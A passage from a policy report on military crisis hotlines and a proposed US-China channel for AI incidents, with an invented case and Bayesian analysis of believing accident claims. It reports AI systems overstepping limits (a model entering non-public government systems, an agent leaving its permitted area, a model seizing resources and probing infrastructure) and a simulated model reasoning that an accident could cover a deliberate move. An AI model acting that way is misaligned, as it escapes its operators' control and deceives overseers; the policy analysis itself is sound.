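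The Obama administration used the centres' cyber channel on 31 October 2016, a week before the presidential election, to warn Russia against further interference. American officials described the reply as noncommittal. They reported no major cyberattack on the voting itself, but nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether the message had any effect. The channel was meant for clearing up misunderstandings, so it was of little use against interference that Washington believed was deliberate.

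The arrangements have deteriorated. The United States suspended a related working group in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity co-ordinator, the official who was supposed to answer the American end of the line. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a Russian Security Council official said that Washington had closed the channel for later talks on cybersecurity.

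The nuclear systems have fared better, although neither government publishes regular proof that they work:

| System | What it requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly | No announced closure |
| Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | Report dangerous nuclear accidents and warning-system events | No expiry date and no known withdrawal |
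| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Staff the centres and pass on notices | No announced closure, but no New START traffic |
| Launch notification agreement (1988) | Give 24 hours' notice of strategic missile launches | No known withdrawal; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending notices |
| Cyber arrangements (2013) | Exchange technical information and notices, and keep a crisis telephone line | Largely dormant; whether the telephone line still works is unclear |

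### American calls to China

The United States and China have also set up many hotlines. They agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. After years of American requests, a defence telephone link followed in February 2008, and the two sides added video in 2015. In 2016 they created a hotline for cybercrime. China-US Focus also mentions direct lines between the two foreign services.

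The defence telephone link works more like a way of arranging a meeting than an emergency line. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* explains that the caller notifies the other side, the other side agrees to talk, and the two sides schedule the conversation and then hold it. Each stage needs bureaucratic approval and has a 48-hour window for a response. If China took the full 48 hours at each of the three stages before the conversation, the two sides would speak six days after the first request.

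The US defence secretary may also be calling a counterpart who lacks the power to stop a military action. When China Brief examined the system in 2024, China's defence minister did mostly military diplomacy and had no seat on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

China's reluctance to take calls predates the defence link. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Freeman and McFarland report that the Chinese Foreign Ministry waited 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher.

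In February 2023, when the US-China defence link was 15 years old, the US Air Force shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the link, which American officials had thought was for exactly this kind of event. China refused the call, and its Defence Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange.

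Other attempts had gone much the same way. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2016, the crew of a Chinese ship that had seized an American underwater drone acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them. During Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his counterpart.

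Freeman and McFarland contrast these failures with a call in autumn 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and Milley used the defence link to tell his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Participants in unofficial Track 2 talks had already passed China's worries to the Pentagon, so Milley knew which fears to address.

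### Why China leaves calls unanswered

Freeman and McFarland say one reason is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the top leadership has decided what to say, which "may take days if not longer". Information in the Chinese system flows down more easily than up, and a junior officer who talks to Americans without permission risks accusations of foreign influence.

The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based on more than 15 years of simulations and talks with Chinese participants, lists what Chinese leaders have to settle first: what caused the crisis, who is to blame, whether it could plausibly be an accident, how to handle it and what situation they want afterwards. A report from the front line may have to pass through a regional command, the military's office for international co-operation and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission before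 it reaches Xi. In 2001, the information that reached the leaders was probably incomplete and distorted. According to the manual, decisions have become somewhat faster under Xi, but officials are still reluctant to pass on bad news. Freeman commented on a draft of the manual, so its agreement with her article is not fully independent evidence.

Slow decisions are only part of the explanation. China gave a political reason for refusing Austin's call in 2023, and Chinese strategists have long argued that safety measures encourage risky American operations. Freeman and McFarland summarise the idea as "seatbelts for speeders": if American commanders know they can defuse a crisis over a collision by telephone, they may fly closer to the Chinese coast. China would then face more of the risk it wanted the United States to stop creating. Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy quoted in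 China Brief, thinks Chinese leaders fear hotlines could "embolden perceived American military provocations".

This argument is hard to test. American surveillance flights near China began long before the defence link, so the link did not cause them, but a reliable line could still encourage more. China's position may deter some flights by leaving the danger in place, but it also gives both governments fewer ways to contain an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice and accepted both a hotline and rules for encounters at sea, while continuing to patrol near each other's coasts.

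Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the difference exists because the two superpowers were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. If they are right, China should become more willing to use crisis lines as its nuclear arsenal grows, but there is little sign of that yet.

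China Brief adds that silence can be a message. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". China Brief concludes that when China does not answer, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. The 2020 call fits that reading, since China answered when it feared an attack. But one successful call is weak evidence, and relying on that reading would be dangerous, because leaders who had not yet agreed on a position would be just as silent as calm ones. The Quincy manual describes the opposite mistake, in which Americans interpret silence as hostility.

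China does use some of these arrangements. At least six hotlines connect Chinese and Indian units along their disputed border, and battalion and brigade commanders can use them immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. China also signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009. It set up a naval hotline with Vietnam, but left calls from the Philippines unanswered as relations worsened. The pattern suggests that China uses these lines where relations are good, or where local commanders face each other every day and neither side would benefit from a scuffle.

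### The working group and the promised memorandum

In 2020, after another bad year in relations, the US and Chinese militaries created a group to discuss crisis communication. Freeman and McFarland point out that China has often negotiated over crisis hotlines after a crisis, though it seldom uses them during one. They think China values the negotiations as a way to repair relations.

The latest round began in November 2025. The Watch reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. The U.S. Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* repeated American support for a wider range of military contacts. Robson (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes* that by July 2026 officials from both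 countries were again signalling an effort to improve communication.

During Xi's state visit in September, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's office for international co-operation led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

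The American account calls the meeting annual. China's Defence Ministry called it the fourth, in a statement published by Global Times (2026). If the Chinese count starts in 2020, the group has met four times in about six years. Neither account mentions the memorandum. The Quincy manual says the group has discussed many of the manual's proposed rules for handling a crisis but has not reached a final agreement on them.

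No public report shows that the two countries have signed the memorandum. In mid-November, the Russian magazine *Profile* relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that divisions within the US administration were slowing the talks, and that negotiators hoped for a result before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account of that meeting on 19 November mentions a plan of action for the relationship as a whole, but no memorandum. The two governments may have signed it privately, though both usually publicise such agreements. The reported delay on the US side fits poorly with the usual account, in which Washington asks for crisis lines and Beijing holds back.

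### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies connects their directors general of military operations. They or their staff normally speak every week. In February 2021, the directors general used the line to renew a ceasefire along the border in Kashmir.

On 7 May 2025, India bombed sites in Pakistan that it linked to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir two weeks earlier. The hotline between the two militaries was open, but Pakistan was not yet ready to stop fighting. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who turned him down and said a severe response was inevitable.

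Three days later, after both sides had attacked each other's air bases, the Pakistani director general, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai at 3.35 pm Indian time. They agreed to stop all military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 pm. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

Indian and Pakistani officers needed a quick way to turn the political decision to stop fighting into orders with a fixed hour. The hotline gave them one, though it did not produce the decision itself. Without a fixed hour, each air force would have had to guess whether the next aircraft was breaking the agreement. American officials had been pressing both governments, and Trump announced the ceasefire before either of them did. Pakistan credited American mediation, while India insisted that the two armies had settled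 the matter directly.

The same hotline had been much less useful in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The missile carried no explosive and killed nobody. India publicly admitted the accident only two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had failed to inform it immediately. The two countries had agreements on ballistic missile tests and on accidents with nuclear weapons, but neither agreement covered an unarmed cruise missile.

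### What the working systems had in common

A line in regular use has practical advantages over one kept for emergencies. American and Soviet operators tested their link every hour, and Indian and Pakistani officers had a weekly call. Faults would show up quickly, and a call did not by itself suggest that something terrible had happened. A call on the US-China defence link, by contrast, is a political event, so agreeing to take it can look like a concession.

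Hotlines also work better when someone is always on duty to receive messages. The risk reduction centres have such officers, and the Indian and Pakistani armies each know whom to call. But the 2013 cyber line depended on a White House post that a later president abolished, and the defence link with China connects to a minister who may need permission to talk.

A set format leaves the sender less to decide. A launch notice needs a date and two locations, and sending it admits no fault. An explanation of an accident is much harder to write, because the sender may not know the cause or may fear accepting blame. Freeman and McFarland favour researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only line with China, on which a junior official could confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. This could help if silence comes from leaders deciding slowly, but it would not change a policy of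 refusing to talk. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). That hotline would face the same difficulty.

Hotlines and notification systems work only if leaders want a way out of a crisis. Johnson and Kosygin both wanted to stay out of the 1967 war, and the Indian and Pakistani officers reached their agreement only once their governments were ready to stop fighting. Leaders who want a way out are also the most likely to use a hotline, so the successes overstate what hotlines can do. Kennedy and Khrushchev found a way out in 1962 using cables, a bicycle messenger and the radio. A better line would have saved them hours in which an accident could have started a war before they reached a settlement.

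## What a channel for AI incidents would have to do

A warning about an AI incident, unlike a missile launch notice, would describe an event the sender did not plan and might not yet understand. Someone would first have to notice the incident, decide it was serious enough to report and get permission to report it. The sender would have to prove its identity, and the other government would have to judge whether the message was true. The two sides would then have to stop the system, share what they learned and agree that the matter was closed. AI makes nearly all of these steps harder than they were for nuclear accidents.

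### Noticing the incident

When something goes wrong with an AI system, a private company may be the first to know, whereas with a nuclear weapon it is usually the armed forces that own it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions a June 2026 case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese military network instead, OpenAI's engineers might have known before anyone in the US government.

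Companies can also learn about problems in the other country. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

Some laws already require companies to report such events. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes California's rules, which cover loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). California normally allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law will give developers about 72 hours, and China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. These deadlines suit an investigation better than a military crisis. The American reports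 go to state agencies, while federal officials would presumably run a channel with Beijing.

Armed forces watch their own systems, but an agent working without supervision may be far outside its permitted area before anyone checks. Intelligence agencies watch for agreed signs that an attack is coming. *Ahead of Beijing*, an article by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, proposes using the same method to detect early signs that people are losing control of an AI system.

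### Setting a threshold

Officials then need to know which events to report. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank. An incident would be a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less accurate, would not count.

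*Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, would give governments 48 hours to report any event that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

The numerical thresholds are easy to apply, but they measure damage. A self-driving car crash that badly injured two people would qualify, although no government would take it for an attack. An AI agent's entry into an early-warning network might not qualify under either definition if it caused no damage, yet a government could easily interpret the intrusion as preparation for a first strike.

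To prevent a war, the threshold for reporting an incident would have to depend on what the other government might believe about it. Officials cannot easily judge that, and the US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents left each side to decide for itself which incidents qualified. A list of examples would reduce the guesswork. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) offers two, including one in which an American autonomous vehicle in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm. The US military wants China to know that whatever the vehicle does next is unintended.

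In Ruhl's other example, China learns that an advanced AI from a company in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have only minutes to respond together. If the list covered only each government's own systems, neither would have agreed to report this.

### Getting permission to speak

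A useful warning reveals something about the sender's capabilities. If a government says that its cyber agent is on a particular server, it admits that it can get in, and the other side will close that route and look for others. Intelligence officers who have spent years gaining access will want to wait and see whether anyone notices. A company may hesitate too, for example because it fears lawsuits or a fall in its share price. Chinese officials also cannot speak to Americans until their leaders have agreed on a position.

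Governments could reduce the delay by deciding in advance what a duty officer may send without asking for approval. The officer could report where the system is, that nobody ordered its actions, and when the next message will come. The officer would not have to explain the cause, which engineers might need days to find. According to AsiaOne, Tianjiao Jiang's proposed hotline would let a government describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" matters most in the first hour, because an officer can say it honestly while knowing very little.

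Elmgren and Koh would restrict the channel to technical facts. They would also make its use voluntary, so that neither side gives up an advantage by joining. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government that hopes its mistake will go unnoticed could still say nothing.

### Proving who sent the message

In 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers. In a crisis, a criminal or a third country could use the same methods to fake a confession or a threat. Video no longer offers much protection, because software can also fake a convincing face.

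Text with a digital signature is safer than a telephone or video call. The sender's terminal uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if someone changes a single word or writes a new message without the secret key. Two governments could exchange their public keys in person and agree to treat a call as an official warning only after a signed message confirms it.

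A signature shows which terminal sent the message, but not whether the officer had permission to send it or whether the content is true. An intruder who controlled the terminal could sign a false warning. The governments would therefore need a second way to confirm an important message, such as an embassy officer with a separate code.

### Judging the message and stopping the system

Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing do not reach people with the expertise to explain an AI incident or judge how serious it is. An incident channel would need such experts on both sides. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the 2024 Geneva talks' drift into politics and trade on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. A similar mismatch on an incident channel would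 delay communication when speed matters most.

Stopping the system may be difficult even if both sides want to. The armed forces can order their own agent to stop, but a company's model may be running in several countries. If criminals are using a model whose weights anyone can download, neither government can switch it off. Bessent told the news site Axios that Chinese models of this kind were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and lacked guardrails. In incidents with such models, the channel could at most help the two governments find the computers involved.

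The defender's own precautions can also block a stop command. An engineer who finds an intruder normally cuts the affected computers off from outside networks. If the intruder is an AI agent that can work without contact with its operators, it keeps running after they can no longer tell it to stop.

### Reporting back and closing the case

The first message will often be wrong in some detail, so the sender needs to be able to correct it without seeming to change its story. Promising updates at fixed times helps, even if the only news is that engineers are still investigating. They may never reproduce the fault, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

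Someone also has to declare the incident over. Otherwise one side may return to normal while the other stays on alert. Closing a case would mean confirming that the system had stopped, that no copies remained and that both sides' forces had stood down. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two countries hold a joint review after each incident and that officials routinely exchange information between incidents. Slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguish continuous information sharing from formal reports of particular incidents. The routine exchanges would keep the staff in practice, as daily notices did for the nuclear risk reduction centres.

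### An invented case: a cyber agent in an early-warning network

Suppose Country A and Country B are nuclear rivals with a working incident channel. Country A's cyber command has sent an autonomous agent to spy on a satellite company. The agent has instructions not to enter nuclear systems. But one of the company's passwords also works on a maintenance server in Country B's early-warning radar network, and the agent mistakes that server for an ordinary commercial one. The times below are invented.

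| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the maintenance server and copies itself to a second computer |
| 6 | Its scanning overloads a link, and the warning centre loses data from one radar |
| 9 | Country B's security software detects an intruder and cuts the network off from outside |
| 12 | Country B's analysts recognise tools that Country A has used before and tell the general staff |
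| 15 | Country A's monitoring software reports that the agent has left its permitted area |
| 22 | An operator in Country A sends a stop command, which cannot get through |
| 24 | Country B puts some of its missile units on alert |
| 26–40 | Officials in Country A argue over whether to admit what has happened |
| 35 | Country A's satellites detect the missile units moving; the officers watching do not know about the agent |
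| 41 | Country A sends a signed warning that its agent entered the network by mistake |
| 48 | The warning reaches Country B's general staff |
| 55 | Country B asks how to stop the agent |
| 70 | Country A sends details of the agent's files and a short command that makes it stop |
| 95 | Country B's engineers, having tested the command on an isolated copy, use it; the agent stops and the radar data return |
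| 180 | Country B ends the alert |

The channel is most useful after minute 48. Without it, Country B's engineers would have to find every copy of an unfamiliar program by themselves while their missile units waited on alert. Country A reveals a secret by sending the command, but it cannot stop its own agent without Country B's help. The officers in Country A who saw the missile units move can also learn that the units were reacting to Country A's agent. Their own colleagues need to tell them this, so a channel between the two countries would not be enough.

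The warning comes too late for the decisions that worry strategists most. It reaches Country B's general staff 42 minutes after the radar data is lost, and an intercontinental missile can arrive in less than 30. If another sensor had raised a false alarm during that time, Country B's leaders would have had to judge it without that radar's data and with a known rival apparently inside the network.

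Most of the delay comes from people. If Country A had let its duty officer send a short warning as soon as the monitoring software raised the alarm at minute 15, and the message had taken the same seven minutes to arrive, the general staff would have read it at minute 22, two minutes before putting the missile units on alert. The drawback is that Country A would occasionally warn of an intrusion that hadn't happened, or one that Country B would never have noticed.

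If Country B's security software had been allowed to strike back automatically at minute 9, no message between people could have arrived in time. Jiang proposed his hotline partly because of automated exchanges of this kind. The hotline could help officials stop such an exchange after the first round, but only limits on what the software may do could prevent one.

### Why "it was an accident" may not be believed

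When Country B's general staff reads the warning, it still has to decide whether the intrusion was an accident. An attacker would have good reason to send the same message, since it is easy to send and might delay a response. Payne's simulated crises provide some evidence of this danger, because a language model in them generated reasoning that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate move.

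Bayes' rule shows how much the message should change the general staff's mind. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the staff begins by thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects a government to send such a message in 95 per cent of accidents and 80 per cent of attacks. The chance of an accident, given the message, is then:

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 54 per cent

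The message has barely helped. Now suppose Country B can see Country A shut the agent down, which it expects in 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. If the shutdown is otherwise unrelated to whether Country A sent a message, the chance of an accident becomes:

(0.90 × 0.543) ÷ (0.90 × 0.543 + 0.10 × 0.457) ≈ 91 per cent

The shutdown is more persuasive because an attacker who stops gives up what it was trying to achieve. The same numbers give these results for other combinations, including a severe crisis in which Country B begins by thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance of an accident:

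| What Country B observes | Chance of an accident, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A message, and nothing else yet | 54% | 12% |
| A message, then a visible shutdown | 91% | 54% |
| A message, but the agent keeps running | 12% | 1% |
| A visible shutdown without a message | 69% | 20% |
| No message, and nothing else yet | 20% | 3% |

In a crisis, even a message and a shutdown together leave Country B close to evenly divided. Promising to stop the agent is also risky, because if the shutdown fails, Country B will be more suspicious than it was before the message. In the invented case, Country A's first stop command fails because Country B has cut off the network, so Country A should ask for help before it promises anything.

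In this example, silence changes the rival's estimate more than a message does, because the government almost always reports its accidents. If it sent a message after only 30 per cent of accidents and 25 per cent of attacks, silence would lower the chance of an accident only from 50 to 48 per cent. A government that often leaves calls unanswered may therefore arouse less suspicion when it says nothing, but it cannot expect its silence to reassure its rival.

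The shutdown figure is probably the weakest assumption. An attacker who has already copied the data it wanted, or left a second program hidden in the network, loses little by stopping. If 60 per cent of attackers would stop, the message and the shutdown together would raise the chance that the intrusion was an accident only to 64 per cent. Besides a shutdown, Country B would want information it could check against its own records, such as a full list of the computers the agent had entered.

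A record of honest reports would make the message more believable. If governments reviewed each incident afterwards and caught most lies, an attacker might save a false explanation for a more important occasion. If attackers sent the message in 40 per cent of cases instead of 80, the message alone would raise the probability that an incident was an accident from 50 to 70 per cent. Joint reviews could therefore help during the next crisis, although building such a record would take years of honest reports about minor incidents.

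### The designs on offer

Jiang's line would connect the two armed forces. In the hypothetical case, it would reach the people who own the agent and those who control the missile units, which could save several minutes of passing messages between ministries. But it could go unanswered during a dispute, as the existing defence link has.

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies, which they expect political disputes to interrupt less. The State Department would lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with companies that build advanced AI. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. This arrangement suits incidents in which a commercial model escapes its developers, but it is less suitable for those involving a military AI agent, because diplomats cannot stop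 such an agent or lower an alert level.

Elmgren and Koh also want other mechanisms to handle clearly hostile acts by a state. That is reasonable once the facts are known, but Country B does not know at minute 12 whether the intrusion is hostile. Elmgren and Koh note that the American nuclear risk reduction centre has a State Department director and a military deputy, but they suggest a deputy from the standards centre for the AI version. If the desk also had a military officer, it would cover more of the incidents that could lead to war. Godek and Elmgren include both military and civilian cybersecurity officials in their design, and would adapt existing defence channels for incidents involving physical military systems.

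Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees commerce and technology, proposed a secure line with China on 7 October 2026, modelled on the Moscow hotline. It would cover major malfunctions, loss of control over autonomous systems and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The two governments had agreed on a channel two weeks earlier. Her plan mostly adds domestic measures: independent safety audits before companies release advanced models, continuous testing, reports of serious failures and protection for employees who raise concerns. These could help Washington learn about an incident in time to report it, but they would need further action by Congress or the government to become binding.

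The Institute for Security and Technology's *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The institute is also developing CATALINK, a global communications system designed to keep working when ordinary networks fail. It is meant to supplement existing hotlines and use open technology that every government can inspect. CATALINK would be valuable if an AI-assisted attack disabled the normal links, or for nuclear rivals without a good line. In the invented case the link works throughout, so a sturdier one would not shorten the 14 minutes that officials in Country A spend arguing.

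Ruhl would go further, with an agreement modelled on the 1971 US-Soviet one. It would require each country to give notice of AI accidents, and perhaps also of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Advance notice would make some incidents easier to interpret, but it would reveal much more than a warning after an accident, and neither government has shown interest in it. MacCarthy and Schonander expect less and favour a regular exchange of technical methods, perhaps with a commitment to make contact between meetings if something urgent happens. They think it is too early to negotiate red lines.

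Bessent's description of the channel is closest to what the two governments have agreed. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said in his speech on 10 November that it would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He had earlier told Axios that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the Americans also intended to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, which could help detect incidents early.

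### What the 2026 agreement leaves open

Neither government has published a threshold for reporting an incident. Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" could include anything from a stolen model to a faulty drone, and "its models" does not clearly cover a model from a third country or a weapon that runs on simpler software. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, either country could mistake a technical fault for an attack even with the channel open.

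Nobody has said who would staff the channel. The US Treasury may have a part because the trade teams have led the talks, but a finance ministry has little reason to keep officers who understand cyber operations on duty at night. An analysis from Fudan University after the May summit predicted that the trade teams would steer the AI talks towards trade. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a July rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior party leaders, to the first meeting. Someone of his rank could approve procedures, but the channel would also need technical officers to follow them.

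The armed forces' role is equally unclear. The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but no public text explains which line would carry a warning about a military AI system. If officials have to settle this after an incident begins, they could spend the first half-hour deciding which line to use. The governments could avoid this by letting either desk accept any warning and requiring it to inform the other immediately.

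The agreement also creates no public duties for a government that receives an alert. It could receive one without confirming receipt, sharing technical details or saying what it intended to do. A duty to confirm receipt within a few minutes should be the easiest to accept, because it reveals nothing about either side's systems. A duty to hold back retaliation while the sender investigates would be much harder to accept, because an attacker could use the delay.

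## Rules for encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft

Rules of conduct aim to prevent incidents, while an incident channel helps after one has occurred. Rival navies have had such rules since the Cold War, but governments wrote them for ships and aircraft with people aboard. Uncrewed craft, remotely piloted or autonomous, now operate in the same seas and skies, and it is often unclear whether the rules apply to them.

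### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped and practised attacks on each other, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the American carrier Essex, killing everyone on board. The United States had proposed talks that spring. The Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

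The agreement regulates behaviour but does not limit the size or weapons of the fleets. Ships must follow the international collision regulations and stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, though the agreement sets no specific distance. A ship watching another must not hamper or endanger it, and no ship may obstruct a carrier that is launching or recovering aircraft. Crews may not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side to simulate an attack, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots may not practise attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. A 1973 protocol also bans simulated attacks on merchant ships.

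Captains need to tell each other what they intend to do, so in 1974 the two navies adopted a table of special signals that ships can send by flag, flashing light or radio. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, also sets out what happens after a suspected violation. The ship reports it promptly, then sends a detailed account within 15 working days, preferably with video. The U.S. Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché without making a diplomatic protest. The two navies then discuss the evidence at their yearly meeting.

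Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow, though it declined the usual lavish entertainment. After Russia annexed Crimea, the navies still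 met in 2016 and 2017, according to the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017), and again in July 2018.

### Did the agreement make encounters safer?

Pedrozo repeats an estimate from an article by a retired American admiral, not an official count, that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in the early 1970s, which could explain part of the fall. But relations were poor again by 1985, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said incidents were still "way down" from the earlier period. That makes it more likely that the rules themselves had an effect.

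They worked less well when the governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. Washington said international law allowed the passage, which Moscow denied. The agreement could not settle this, since it applies only beyond territorial waters.

A second agreement partly filled that gap. The American and Soviet military chiefs signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in June 1989, and it came into force in January 1990. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) gives the text, which covers four peacetime dangers:

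- entering the other country's territory by mistake or in distress
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- dangerously hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area"
- dangerously interfering with the networks that control the other side's forces

The agreement requires both governments to approve a Special Caution Area before it is established. It also created a joint military commission to meet at least once a year.

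### The American and Chinese rules

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 between the United States and China provides for regular meetings on safety at sea. In November 2014, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) added rules for how their ships should behave. This non-binding document draws on the international collision regulations and on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals and precautions that Pacific navies had adopted that year.

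In September 2015, the United States and China added an annex with rules for encounters between aircraft. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that these rules are loose. Crews should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", which gives a pilot ordered to drive off a surveillance aircraft wide latitude to depart from them. The annex also asks aircrew to avoid "uncivil language".

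Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, argued against copying the US-Soviet agreement. Both superpowers wanted their navies to be free to sail anywhere, while China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. An agreement between navies also would not have bound the Chinese civilian agencies and fishing boats that did most of the harassing. Only one of the five Chinese vessels that obstructed the American surveillance ship Impeccable in 2009 belonged to the navy. Pedrozo also thought China's navy was too weak to deserve equal treatment, but that argument is weaker now that China's navy has more warships than the American navy.

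The two militaries held their latest annual meeting under the 1998 agreement from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai, after a working group met in Hawaii in May. They reviewed how well each side had followed the 2014 rules and chose topics for a working group in 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention new rules or uncrewed craft. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that the two sides need to keep refining their rules.

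### What changes when nobody is aboard

On 15 December 2016, sailors from a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from the Philippine port of Subic Bay. The American survey ship Bowditch, which was about to recover the glider, radioed to ask for it back, without success. China said it had picked up an unidentified device that might endanger shipping. The United States called the seizure unlawful, and China returned the glider five days later.

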